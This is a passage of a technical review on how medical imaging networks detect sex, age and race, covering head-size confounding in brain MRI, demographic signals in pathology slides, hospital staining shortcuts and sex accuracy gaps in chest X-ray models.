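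DeCasien, Guma and colleagues (2022), in *Sex differences in the human brain*, object that the review gave too much weight to small studies with incompatible corrections. They prefer an analysis of about 40,000 UK Biobank scans by Williams and colleagues, in which 409 of 620 brain measures differed by sex after adjustment for brain size, age and technical factors. The median difference was 0.13 standard deviations, or an AUROC of 0.54. DeCasien, Guma and colleagues also overlaid maps from three other groups, in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found a core of regions that differed by sex in the same direction.

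Eliot replies that few regions agreed across all three groups, and that many of those maps contradict the Williams study. The hippocampus is larger in men in the overlay but about 1.5% larger in women in Williams's results. The correction could easily cause a disagreement of that size. In the earlier example, dividing by head size created by itself a difference of 2.6%, more than the largest difference Eliot accepts as real.

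The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Both reject the idea of two distinct types of brain and describe the average regional differences as small. They disagree about whether these differences are reproducible enough to matter. That question doesn't quite fit an audit, because a classifier can combine many differences that are each too small to be interesting. Eliot writes in The Conversation's *You don't have a male or female brain* that accuracy falls to 60% with proper control for head size. The matched result of 92.6% is strong evidence that 60% is not a general limit.

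Scans of brain activity have produced a similar argument. Stanford Medicine (2024) reports that a network built by Ryali, Menon and colleagues identified sex more than 90% of the time from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity. The main data came from 775 women and 733 men aged 20 to 35 who, according to BrainFacts' *AI Targets Location Where Female and Male Brains Differ*, let their minds wander in the scanner. The network also worked on scans from other sites in the United States and Europe. The Stanford team takes no position on whether the differences come from biology or from the different lives men and women lead.

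Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not so binary or generalizable* that the network misclassified 18% of people outside its original sample, and that the Stanford team never tested the role of brain volume. Head size alone gives about the same accuracy as the network's 82%. The network could therefore have been measuring head size, although the similar accuracy doesn't show that it was. Testing it on men and women with heads of the same size would be a simple check.

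Newer results make head size a less likely explanation for sex differences in brain activity in general. Liu, Mahony and colleagues (2026), in *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior*, predicted the sex of 978 young adults from regional volumes with 86% accuracy, which fell to 65% after regressing out total grey matter. Activity during seven tasks predicted sex with 88% accuracy. If activity were mainly a proxy for size, people whose volumes were typical of their sex should also have had activity typical of their sex, but the two were only weakly correlated.

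### Confounder or biology?

Head size is a mediator, like frame size in the earlier example. Researchers should control for it if they want to know whether male and female brains of the same size are organised differently, but not if they want to know whether an encoder's information about sex comes from the patient or the scanner.

Whether a diagnostic tool should treat head size as a confounder depends on what the doctor needs to know. For Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks the hippocampus, it should, since a hippocampus that is small only because the whole head is small is no cause for concern. A tool that applied one cut-off to raw volumes would flag too many healthy women, whose heads are smaller on average. Simply scaling volumes by head size could reverse the error. After scaling, the right hippocampus looked 0.8 standard deviations larger in women than in men, so a single cut-off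 would tend to miss shrinkage in women. How to correct for head size is a medical decision.

If the doctor instead compares two scans of the same patient taken a year apart, head size has not changed, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A surgeon who wants to know a tumour's volume needs the actual figure in millilitres, so correcting it for head size would be a mistake.

### Separating anatomy from contrast

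A sex signal in a brain scan might come partly from the scanner, even without correction for head size. The brightness of each tissue in an MRI scan depends on the scanner and on settings such as the repetition time and echo time, which control the timing of the radio pulses. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) split each scan into an anatomy part and a contrast part, then trained separate models on each.

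The contrast part comes from a pair of encoders, one for scans and one for the recorded settings. They were trained to produce similar outputs when a scan and a set of settings belonged together, and different outputs when they didn't. The result is a list of 512 numbers that mostly reflects how the machine took the picture. The anatomy part comes from another network, which redraws the scan, keeping its shapes but suppressing differences in brightness. This network was trained to give the same patch of brain a similar appearance whatever the settings.

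Avci and colleagues then checked the split with probes on 500 people from OASIS-3, a collection of scans of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Probes on the anatomy part predicted intracranial volume with an R² of 0.953 and an average error of 31 cm³. They also identified which of 15 scanner and protocol groups a scan came from 42.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Probes on the contrast part identified the group 70.2% of the time but also predicted intracranial volume with an R² of 0.805.

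The separation is therefore far from complete, and leaked information about head volume could reveal sex. Avci and colleagues argue that most of the head-volume signal is not a leak, because the recorded settings alone, without any image, predicted head volume with an R² of 0.739. They attribute this to settings and patients varying together across sites. However, all 500 people came from one collection, and the average error reported for the settings was 94 cm³. If head sizes varied as much as they do in the UK Biobank, that error would correspond to an R² of only about 0.34, and the contrast part's error of 88 cm³ to about 0.42.

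The main results are from T1-weighted scans, the standard type for showing anatomy, from OASIS-3, the Human Connectome Project (HCP) and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). The table gives balanced accuracy for sex, which averages the share of women and the share of men classified correctly. Random guessing gives 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Raw scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
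|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| OASIS-3 | OASIS-3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| ADNI | ADNI | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| HCP | HCP | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| OASIS-3 | ADNI | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| OASIS-3 | HCP | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| ADNI | OASIS-3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| ADNI | HCP | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| HCP | OASIS-3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| HCP | ADNI | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

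When models were trained and tested on all three collections together, suppressing contrast did not lower the score for predicting sex, so anatomy is enough to predict sex as well as raw scans do. Anatomy was also enough for race, where models scored 0.91 from raw scans, 0.93 from anatomy and 0.68 from contrast. The race scores are less reliable because ADNI had only 84 Black participants. When tested on ADNI, a model trained on OASIS-3 anatomy scored 0.99, while one trained on ADNI's own anatomy scored only 0.82.

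Acquisition probably explains less of the contrast score than it seems to. If the sexes in OASIS-3 differ in head size as they do in the UK Biobank, a head-size leak with an R² between 0.42 and 0.805 would by itself give a balanced accuracy of 0.68 to 0.76, and the observed score was 0.71. The HCP result also supports this view. Its contrast score was the highest of the three, even though the project took its main scans on a single machine with one protocol, which leaves little room for acquisition to differ between men and women.

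The age results show a clearer acquisition effect, like the one in the two-hospital example. With all three collections pooled, the contrast part predicted age with an average error of 5.2 years. HCP participants were 29 on average, and those in the other two collections were in their seventies. Recognising the collection and guessing its average age would give an error of roughly 5.4 years, so the contrast part evidently contained little information about age beyond which collection a scan came from. The average error was 4.4 years for anatomy and 3.9 for raw scans.

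Avci and colleagues repeated the comparison in OASIS-3 with two other types of scan. On T2-weighted scans, sex scores were 0.91 from raw images and 0.90 from anatomy. On FLAIR scans, which darken the fluid around the brain, anatomy reached 0.83 and raw images 0.71, so removing contrast improved the score. They caution that the models for anatomy and raw scans were much larger than the one for contrast, which may account for some of the difference in their scores.

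### What transfer between sites can show

If a model can still predict sex at a new site, it is more likely to be relying on biology, because scanner settings there may not be related to sex in the same way. Models trained on anatomy from the scans of older people in ADNI and OASIS-3 predicted sex in young HCP adults with balanced accuracies of 0.81 and 0.82, while the accuracy of models trained on the raw scans fell to 0.62 and 0.65. For models trained on image contrast, accuracy fell to about 0.50, which is chance level, in four of the six transfers between datasets.

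A failure to transfer is weaker evidence. Models trained on HCP anatomy scored only 0.61 on ADNI, but this doesn't prove that the anatomical signal in HCP came from the scanner. A more likely reason is that the models were trained on no one over 36, and brains shrink with age. Age estimates failed even more clearly. The model trained on raw HCP scans was wrong by 42 years on average in ADNI, whose participants were about 46 years older, so it must have kept predicting ages close to those in its training data.

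A model can also have a balanced accuracy of 0.50 when its scores still carry information about sex. If a new scanner shifts every score upwards, the model may classify everyone as male, which gives exactly 0.50, even though the men still score higher than the women. Reporting the AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, would distinguish this case from one in which the scores carry no information about sex.

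Successful transfer between sites can also mislead when the sites share a confound. The contrast model trained on ADNI scored 0.70 on OASIS-3, nearly as high as the one trained on OASIS-3 itself. Leaked information about head size would transfer this way because head size is a physical trait. But both datasets come from studies of Alzheimer's disease in older people, and if male and female volunteers differ in how ill they are or how still they lie in the scanner, those differences would transfer too.

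### Alzheimer's classifiers trained on skewed data

If the sex signal is mostly anatomical, making scanners more alike will not stop a diagnostic network from using it. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, tested how much harm such use can do. They first confirmed that two standard networks, a ResNet and a SwinTransformer, could recognise sex and race in the same three collections. They then trained both networks on ADNI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

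In the baseline data, the mix of men and women within each diagnosis was about the same for training and testing. In the skewed data, one sex was over-represented among the training patients with Alzheimer's disease and the other among the healthy people in the training set. The test set reversed this pattern. The overall share of people with the disease stayed the same, so a change in prevalence could not explain a drop in performance. The researchers built two skewed datasets for sex and one for race.

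Both sex-skewed training sets markedly reduced performance, more for recognising Alzheimer's disease than for recognising healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for those that were rare. For example, a network trained mostly on men with the disease and healthy women would tend to miss the disease in women. The drop is close to a worst case because the test set reversed the skew. A hospital whose patients resembled the training data might not notice a problem.

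The race skew did less damage, but it was also weaker, because ADNI had too few Black participants to make it stronger. The SwinTransformer lost more accuracy than the ResNet on Black patients with Alzheimer's disease. Achara and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few of these patients to learn what the disease looks like. If so, the cause would be a shortage of data rather than a shortcut.

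They also tried to show that the skewed networks used the same parts of the brain as networks trained to recognise sex. They ranked brain regions by importance for each network using Grad-CAM heatmaps, then subtracted the baseline diagnostic network's ranks. The resulting differences for the skewed and sex-recognition networks had correlations of 0.85 and 0.59 for the ResNet and 0.66 and 0.67 for the SwinTransformer. These figures overstate the similarity, because subtracting the same baseline from two unrelated rankings produces a correlation of about 0.5 even without shared regions. A permutation test that allowed for this was significant for both networks with the first sex-skewed set, but for neither with the second.

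The experiment is therefore good evidence that the diagnostic networks used sex, but weaker evidence about where in the brain that information came from. Head size is an obvious possible source, and repeating the experiment with men and women matched for head size would show how much of the damage it causes.

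## Sex, age and race in tissue slides

A tissue slide has no bodily clue to sex as obvious as head size in a brain scan. It holds a slice of tissue a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, usually stained with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The Harvard researcher Kun-Hsing Yu, quoted by Caruso in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, calls reading demographics from a slide a "mission impossible" for a human pathologist.

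Networks can predict sex, age and race from tissue slides, with very uneven success. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, by Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), covers 1,302,440 slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. It is the largest attempt so far to check whether a demographic signal remains among patients who share a diagnosis.

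### Twenty-five organs

A slide is far too large for an encoder to process at once, so Chen and colleagues cut each one into tiles and ran every tile through a frozen encoder, which turned it into 384 numbers. One case, meaning the tissue from one organ that a pathologist examined together, could supply up to 100,000 tiles. A second network then gave each tile a weight and averaged them,

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ,

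where hᵢ is the list of numbers for tile i and the weights a add up to 1. It predicted the attribute from z. This network learns which tiles to attend to as well as how to read them, so it can find information that a linear probe would miss.

The researchers trained separate networks for each organ and attribute. They predicted sex in 19 organs, leaving out the breast, prostate, placenta and female reproductive organs. They divided age into six bands and race into five categories, then scored each group against all the others and averaged the results. The mean AUROC across organs was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age and 0.662 for race.

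Scores differed widely between organs. Predictions of sex scored 0.970 in the stomach and 0.965 in the colon and rectum, but only 0.604 in the brain and 0.594 in the pancreas. Part of this spread probably reflects the amount of data, since the pancreas had the fewest cases (925) and the lowest score for all three attributes. The amount of data can't explain all of it, because the thyroid and the lung each supplied a little over 3,000 cases, yet sex scored 0.931 in the thyroid and 0.660 in the lung.

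Among racial groups, the networks identified Black patients best (0.753) and the mixed category "Other" hardly at all (0.538). Among age bands, they identified the youngest and oldest patients best, as expected, since each band in the middle has similar bands on both sides.

The age scores may be slightly too high. For sex and race, the researchers kept all of a patient's cases together in either the training or the test data, but for age they split by case. The breast data contain 46,145 cases from 37,426 patients, so up to about 30% of the test cases could come from women whose other tissue was in the training data.

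### Balancing groups and sorting by diagnosis

Chen and colleagues applied a series of controls. The table gives mean AUROCs across organs.

| Training and scoring | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Balanced groups | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Ordinary training, scored within diagnoses | 0.818 | 0.712 | 0.650 |
| Training in random sets of patients | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
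| Training in sets of patients with similar diagnoses | 0.697 | 0.653 | 0.594 |

Balancing meant resampling the training cases so that the network saw each sex, age band or racial group equally often. Predictions of race worsened the most, and did so in all 25 organs, but the drops were small. Small drops don't rule out a confounder, since the invented example of two hospitals had one even though the group totals were equal.

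Diagnosis is a more plausible explanation, because different groups get different diseases. A language model split each pathology report into specimens and copied out each diagnosis verbatim. A second model turned each diagnosis into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar texts got similar lists. The researchers then grouped each organ's lists with k-means, which places k centres, assigns each specimen to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its specimens, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

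To choose k, they used the silhouette score. For one specimen it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that they run into one another.

The breast data formed ten clusters, with labels such as fibroadenoma (a benign lump) and invasive carcinoma. Patients' ages differed between clusters as expected. Women aged 20 to 34 made up 30.3% of the fibroadenoma cluster but 10.2% of all breast cases, and women aged 75 and over made up 23.6% of the invasive carcinoma cluster but 12.5% of all breast cases.

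A network could exploit those differences, so Chen and colleagues scored the predictions again inside each cluster and averaged the results by cluster size:

AUROC within clusters = Σ (nₖ / N) × Aₖ,

where Aₖ is the AUROC in cluster k, nₖ its number of cases and N the total. For age in the breast, the score fell from 0.882 to 0.874, and for race from 0.750 to 0.743. Shuffling the cluster labels changed the average score by less than 0.001, so merely dividing the data into smaller pieces doesn't explain the drop.

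This is strong evidence that the broad type of diagnosis contributes little to the age signal in breast tissue, because a network that used only a case's cluster would score 0.50 within clusters.

In other organs, the predictions depended more on diagnosis. In the liver, the AUROC for age fell from 0.669 to 0.604, a loss of more than a third of the signal above chance. Diagnosis and sex were most closely linked in lymph nodes, with a Cramér's V of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because surgeons remove many lymph nodes during operations for breast cancer. With two clusters of equal size and as many men as women, a link of that strength would by itself give an AUROC of 0.75. Yet scoring within clusters lowered the AUROC for sex in lymph nodes only from 0.960 to 0.927.

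### What a cluster leaves in

Patients in one cluster can still have quite different diseases. Howard and colleagues note that younger women with breast cancer tend to have higher-grade (more abnormal-looking) tumours, and that older women more often have the lobular type. Both differences are visible under a microscope and can occur within a cluster labelled invasive carcinoma. If 60% of the younger women in such a cluster and 30% of the older women had high-grade tumours, grade alone would separate the two age groups with an AUROC of 0.65.

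The breast, which Chen and colleagues chose as their worked example, is a poor organ for testing this because its clusters were the least distinct of all 25 organs, with a silhouette score of 0.144. Lymph nodes raise a similar problem. If a cluster of healthy nodes mixes nodes from the armpit, removed with breast cancers, and nodes from the pelvis, removed with prostate cancers, a network that distinguishes the two regions will also distinguish sex.

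Korot compared eyes with and without disease at the fovea, which is a single, clearly defined trait. Clusters of report text cover every diagnosis in a hospital system, but they also reflect how pathologists write. Many reports use standard phrases, and if two departments use different phrases for the same finding, their reports could end up in different clusters.

### Why the researchers needed random sets

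Scoring within clusters does not change what the network has learned. A network trained on all the data may have learned to use diagnosis and, as a result, failed to learn subtler cues. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained new networks on small sets of cases. Each set contained one case from every demographic group, all from the same diagnosis cluster, so diagnosis was little help in telling them apart.

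These networks predicted sex with a mean AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.822 for balanced training. The researchers also trained networks on sets drawn at random from all diagnoses, and those reached 0.702. Training in sets therefore accounted for 0.120 of the 0.125 drop, and the diagnosis constraint for the other 0.005. Without the random-set comparison, diagnosis would appear to supply more than a third of the sex signal above chance.

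The likely reason is that the new networks were trained on far less data. To save computing time, the researchers limited the number of sets in each of the 50 passes through the data. By their rules, balanced training for sex in the colon used about 24,000 cases per pass, while training in sets used at most 1,024 pairs, or 2,048 cases. The AUROC for that task fell from 0.962 to 0.727. Sets for race had up to five members, so the same limit allowed more cases, and the signal for race fell by a smaller share than the signal for sex. Training in sets also changed how the network updated its weights, which may have contributed.

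The useful comparison is therefore between random sets and diagnosis sets. The diagnosis constraint lowered the mean AUROC by 0.005 for sex, 0.017 for age and 0.013 for race. The age figures for training in sets are not quite comparable with the earlier rows of the table, because the researchers had to drop rare age bands in the prostate and placenta. In some organs the drop was much larger than average. When predicting race from mouth tissue, the score fell from 0.588 to 0.546, losing almost half of its margin above chance.

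The scores after this control are low partly because training was shortened. For sex in stomach slides, the network with shortened training scored 0.865 in diagnosis sets, while the fully trained network scored 0.968 within diagnosis clusters. The second figure better indicates how much information about sex the slides contain.

### Stomach, breast and skin

Chen and colleagues looked for explanations of three signals that survived: sex in the stomach, age in the breast (0.816 in diagnosis sets) and race in the skin (0.728). They had a language model search the medical literature and then check its own claims against the papers. Nobody checked these claims independently, so they are leads to follow up.

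Age in breast tissue has the most convincing biological explanation. The milk-producing glands shrink as women get older, and the proportions of gland, fibrous tissue and fat change. Having had children is also linked to differences in these glands, so these features don't reflect age alone.

The search suggested that men and women differ in their types of stomach cancer and in how the stomach lining responds to the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, but it also found a study that reported no significant sex difference in the wasting of the lining. Sex was almost as easy to predict in the colon, the gallbladder (0.949) and the thyroid, which further weakens explanations specific to the stomach.

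A feature shared by many tissues would fit that pattern better. More than 70 years ago, biologists noticed that the nuclei of some cells differ between the sexes. In female neurons, the difference is a dark spot called the Barr body, which is the switched-off X chromosome. But it is only about a thousandth of a millimetre across, or about two pixels at the magnification these networks used. The brain, which is full of neurons, also had one of the lowest scores for sex, though it had few cases.

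Pigment in the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, is the most obvious feature a network could use to predict race. An earlier study by members of the same team found that networks predicting race from skin slides relied partly on the epidermis. But pigment can't explain the scores of 0.776 in the stomach or 0.734 in the placenta, and even in skin there are other possible explanations. Doctors may sample different parts of the body in different racial groups, or skin with different exposure to the sun.

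Doctors may also use different criteria to decide whom to biopsy in different groups. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which the frequency of biopsies for psoriasis differed by race. If doctors biopsy one group routinely and another only when the rash looks unusual, the slides will show a difference between the groups that doesn't exist among all people with psoriasis. Comparing only patients with psoriasis doesn't remove this difference, because it arises among patients with the same diagnosis.

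A signal that persists within diagnoses could therefore come from the body, finer differences in disease, the choice of whom to biopsy or the way the slide was prepared. A signal that disappears could still be biological if age affects the image through the disease.

### Slides that reveal the hospital

Mount Sinai stains and scans its routine slides centrally. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, the archive most researchers use, each contributing hospital preserved, stained and scanned tissue in its own way. Preparation is therefore a less likely source of the signal at Mount Sinai than in the atlas. According to *Pathology Foundation Models*, the atlas holds about 29,000 slides, and more than 80% of its patients have European ancestry.

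Howard and colleagues trained networks to recognise which hospital had submitted a slide. The AUROC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. The hospitals also treated different patients, but a network given only the recorded traits of patients and tumours averaged an AUROC of only 0.623. The image networks must therefore rely mostly on something the records don't contain, and staining is the most likely candidate.

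The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which shifts the colours of every image towards a common standard. Hospital recognition still averaged above 0.85 with every method the team tried, including conversion to greyscale. The hospitals' images differed more in texture than in colour, and recolouring barely changed the texture.

The team tested how well normalisation removes a stain difference of known size. They took breast cancer slides from a single hospital and altered the colour of 23 of them by up to 5%. A network identified the altered slides perfectly before normalisation, and still had an AUROC of 0.934 after the most effective method was applied.

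Since normalisation doesn't remove the hospital's signature, Howard and colleagues recommend making it useless, by never testing a network on a hospital that supplied training data. They divide the hospitals into k groups and test on each group in turn, after training on the others. A random division could put most patients with a given trait into one group, so they choose the division that minimises

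Σ over groups c and trait values f of (N_cf − N_f / k)²,

where N_cf is the number of patients in group c with trait value f, and N_f is the number in the whole dataset. Each hospital must belong to exactly one group. In 32 of 58 tasks, this balanced the groups as well as ignoring hospitals would have done.

With ordinary splits, 56 of the 58 traits looked predictable. When each hospital's slides were kept on one side of the split, 51 of these scores fell and 20 traits were no longer detectable. Scores for traits that pathologists can see, such as grade, mostly stayed about the same. Scores for genetic ancestry collapsed in breast cancer, as described earlier, and in squamous lung cancer the AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.504, which is close to chance.

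A few scores fell well below 0.50. For example, the AUROC for one gene fusion in lung cancer dropped from 0.637 to 0.417. Missing information alone would leave a score near 0.50, but estimates for rare mutations are unstable, and a network that has linked a trait to one hospital's staining can be consistently wrong at another hospital with similar colours.

Such a link can harm individual predictions, as it did at the University of Chicago, the only hospital whose breast cancer patients mostly had African ancestry. Networks trained partly on its slides wrongly assigned African ancestry more often than networks trained on none of them. This result rests on 20 patients, only three of whom had European ancestry. The team counted 2,206 image tiles as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

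Larger encoders have not solved the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) checked whether each image's 50 nearest neighbours in several foundation models shared its cancer type or its hospital. Cancer type dominated only in Virchow2. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found instead that newer models give more weight to biology than to stain or scanner, but even the best lost 6% to 10% in accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a few such slides to the training data recovered much of the loss.

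Another approach adjusts the representations after the encoder has produced them. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* used a statistical method to even out differences between hospitals in the atlas, where race and hospital were closely linked. The AUROC for race then fell by 0.364 in colon cancer and 0.186 in stomach cancer with one pathology encoder, but did not fall with an encoder trained on everyday photographs. The large drops don't prove that the signal was technical, because this correction can also remove biological differences, as keeping hospitals apart can.

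Chen and colleagues' slides were stained centrally rather than in dozens of laboratories, which makes the race signal at Mount Sinai harder to dismiss. But surgeons in different hospitals of the system may leave tissue in preservative for different lengths of time, and stains and scanners change over the years. None of the controls held the hospital, the scanner or the year fixed. Mount Sinai's chest X-rays had already shown that departments within one institution can each leave a recognisable trace. It would help to test the networks on slides from elsewhere, as Avci and colleagues did with brain scans, and Chen and colleagues call for independent cohorts.

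### Gaps in diagnosing cancer

Two studies measured whether pathology networks diagnose some groups less accurately. In the first, Vaidya, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on The Cancer Genome Atlas and a European brain tumour collection, both with mostly White patients, and tested them on more than 4,300 patients. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports that the networks were more accurate for White than for Black patients in all three tasks. The gap was 3.7% for breast cancer subtypes, 10.9% for lung cancer subtypes and 16% for a brain tumour mutation that affects how patients respond to treatment.

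Giving more weight to under-represented patients in training barely narrowed these gaps, although a similar method had removed almost the whole gap in heart MRI. One possible reason is that the few Black patients in the atlas came from a few hospitals, so repeating their slides also repeats those hospitals' staining. Switching to foundation models narrowed the gaps more but did not close them. According to Mass General Brigham, the size of the gaps is uncertain because some groups had few patients.

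Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2025) tested four pathology models on 20 types of cancer and found gaps in performance by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and types of breast cancer in younger patients. Caruso describes three explanations. The first is that some groups supplied fewer samples, although gaps appeared even where the numbers of samples were similar. The second is that some cancers are rarer in certain groups. The third is that the models seemed to detect mutations and use them as a sign of the cancer type, which works less well in groups where those mutations are less common.

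The third explanation is plausible, since Howard and colleagues found that several mutations remained detectable when hospitals were kept separate. If it is correct, the mutation is a shortcut that comes from the tumour itself, and standardising stains would not remove it. Yu goes further and says the models rely on demographic patterns to make a diagnosis. Gaps in accuracy between groups are weak evidence for that, because too few samples would also produce them, and in an archive from many hospitals they may partly reflect differences between laboratories.

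The team's remedy, FAIR-Path, trains the network with contrastive learning, which moves some representations closer together and others further apart. The training emphasises differences between cancer types and plays down differences between demographic groups. It reduced the gaps by about 88% without requiring a training set in which every group was fairly represented.

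## The accuracy gap between women and men in chest X-ray models

Networks that read chest X-rays often diagnose disease more accurately in one sex than in the other. Breast tissue is one suspected cause, and researchers can test it more directly than most biological explanations because they can crop out the part of the image where it lies.

### Changing the share of women in the training data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that networks see too few women in training. They used the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images in each training set. The sets were equal in size, and both sexes had the same number of cases of each disease, so differences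 in disease rates could not affect the result. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and tested the networks on men and women separately.

AUROCs for each sex were lower when networks were trained only on the other sex. Even when a sex supplied a quarter of the training images, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with balanced training. Networks trained on one sex alone were not significantly better for that sex than networks trained on balanced data. The pattern was the same in CheXpert and with two other network designs.

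These comparisons show how the ratio of women to men in the training data affects accuracy for each sex separately. They do not show that balanced data makes a model equally accurate for both, and sometimes it doesn't. In a case described in the teaching notes of FAIMI, a workshop series on fairness in medical imaging, a network trained only on women still did better on men, so a shortage of women in the training data cannot explain that gap.

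Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the effect of the training set's sex ratio to structural differences between male and female images. Anatomy is one such difference, but replacing men with women in a training set also changes which wards, machines and stages of disease the images come from. The experiment therefore does not show whether a remaining gap comes from anatomy or from these other differences.

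### The breast hypothesis

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) set out to separate the two explanations in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias ...?* The anatomical hypothesis is physically plausible because breast tissue weakens X-rays, so less radiation reaches the detector behind it. The lung in that area is then underexposed, which could hide a faint finding from a radiologist or a network.

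Weng and colleagues used the NIH collection and the 190,299 frontal images from 64,224 patients in CheXpert. Before testing the hypothesis, they had to address a feature of both collections that can produce an accuracy gap unrelated to anatomy.

### A few patients with many images

The number of images per patient ranges from 1 to 184 in the NIH collection and from 1 to 89 in CheXpert. More than half of the patients with a disease have over five images, compared with less than a quarter of those without.

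Suppose a test set contains 100 women and 100 men with a collapsed lung, and a network detects the disease in 80 of the women and 80 of the men. Everyone has one image, except for one woman whose disease the network misses and one man whose disease it detects, who have 101 each. Images of the same patient look alike, so assume the network gives the same output for all of them. Assume also that it outputs only yes or no and produces no false positives.

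| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients recognised | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Images recognised | 80 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| AUROC, counting each patient once | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, counting every image | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Two patients created a gap of 0.25, which is purely a sampling artefact. The 200 images of women have an effective sample size of about 4, which means they are about as informative as single images of four women. The effective size is the square of the total number of images divided by the sum of the squares of the number of images from each patient, or 200² / (99 × 1² + 101²).

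The same skew affects training. If these were training images, one woman would supply just over half of the female examples of the disease, and the network could learn the appearance of her ribs and tubes as well as her collapsed lung.

### One image per patient

Weng and colleagues therefore kept one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease if any did. They trained separate networks for each disease on ten random splits, with women making up 0%, 50% or 100% of the training set. Their test sets had equal numbers of men and women, but the share with the disease could differ between the sexes, as it does in the full collections.

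Weng and colleagues preferred diseased images because of errors in the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. When a report says only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, such software may record "no finding" even if the patient is still ill. Preferring diseased images raised the AUROCs considerably compared with choosing each patient's image at random, especially in the NIH collection. They take this as evidence of widespread label errors.

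The rule may also have made the task easier, because it limits the healthy group to patients who never had a positive label. A random choice also includes patients X-rayed shortly before or after an episode of the disease, whose images may be correctly labelled but hard to distinguish from positive ones.

### Six diseases in two collections

Six diseases have labels in both collections. In most cases, the models were not consistently more accurate for the sex with more training images, so the training mix alone cannot explain the gap. For pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse, models tested on the NIH collection were more accurate for men even when all the training images came from women. In CheXpert, they were more accurate for women. Every patient now supplied only one image, so patients with many images cannot explain either result.

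The researchers tested the breast hypothesis directly by cutting off the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. AUROCs fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

They also trained pneumothorax networks on equal numbers of men and women from one collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection supplied the training data. The gap must therefore come from something about the NIH test images, their labels or their patients, and not just from what a network learns from NIH training data.

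### Anatomy as a set of premises

The case against anatomy can be written as two arguments:

1. If anatomy caused the gap, the gap for a given disease would favour the same sex in different datasets. For pneumothorax it favours men in one and women in the other.
2. If breast tissue caused the gap, removing the breasts would shrink it. Cropping them out left the gap in place.

The first argument rules out anatomy as the only cause, but anatomy could still contribute. If anatomy lowered women's AUROC by 0.02 everywhere and something specific to CheXpert raised it by 0.04, women's AUROC would be 0.02 higher than men's in CheXpert. The reversal shows that something specific to a dataset can outweigh anatomy's effect. Anatomy could also matter more at one hospital than at another, for example if more of its patients are X-rayed lying down.

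Other studies disagree about the overall direction of the gap. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports higher AUROCs for men in every collection that recorded sex, including CheXpert, where men scored 0.853 and women 0.798. In *CLARiTy* (2025), however, the average over diseases on the official NIH test set differed between the sexes by only 0.001 to 0.003. Such averages can hide gaps that favour men for one disease and women for another. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 133 models by resampling whole patients and found significant sex gaps in AUROC in only one of five chest X-ray collections. If anatomy had a substantial effect in every collection, the results should have been more consistent.

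The second argument against the breast hypothesis holds even though cropping removes the bottom of the lungs as well as the breasts. Fluid collects there in upright patients, and much of the heart lies in the same region, so the cropped images test a different and harder task. But if breasts had been hiding the lower lungs, women would have had less useful information there to lose, so cropping should have hurt men more and narrowed the gap.

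A more serious objection is that breasts can affect the part of the image that remains after cropping. Many X-ray machines set the exposure automatically based on how much radiation passes through the body, and software then adjusts the contrast of the whole image. Cropping the finished image doesn't undo these effects or remove other differences in anatomy, such as the size of the lungs and ribcage. The cropping result is therefore good evidence against a local breast shadow as the main cause, but weaker evidence against anatomy in general. In heart MRI, cropping to the heart did narrow a racial gap. A better test for chest X-rays would compare women with more and less breast tissue at the same hospital.

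### Label errors

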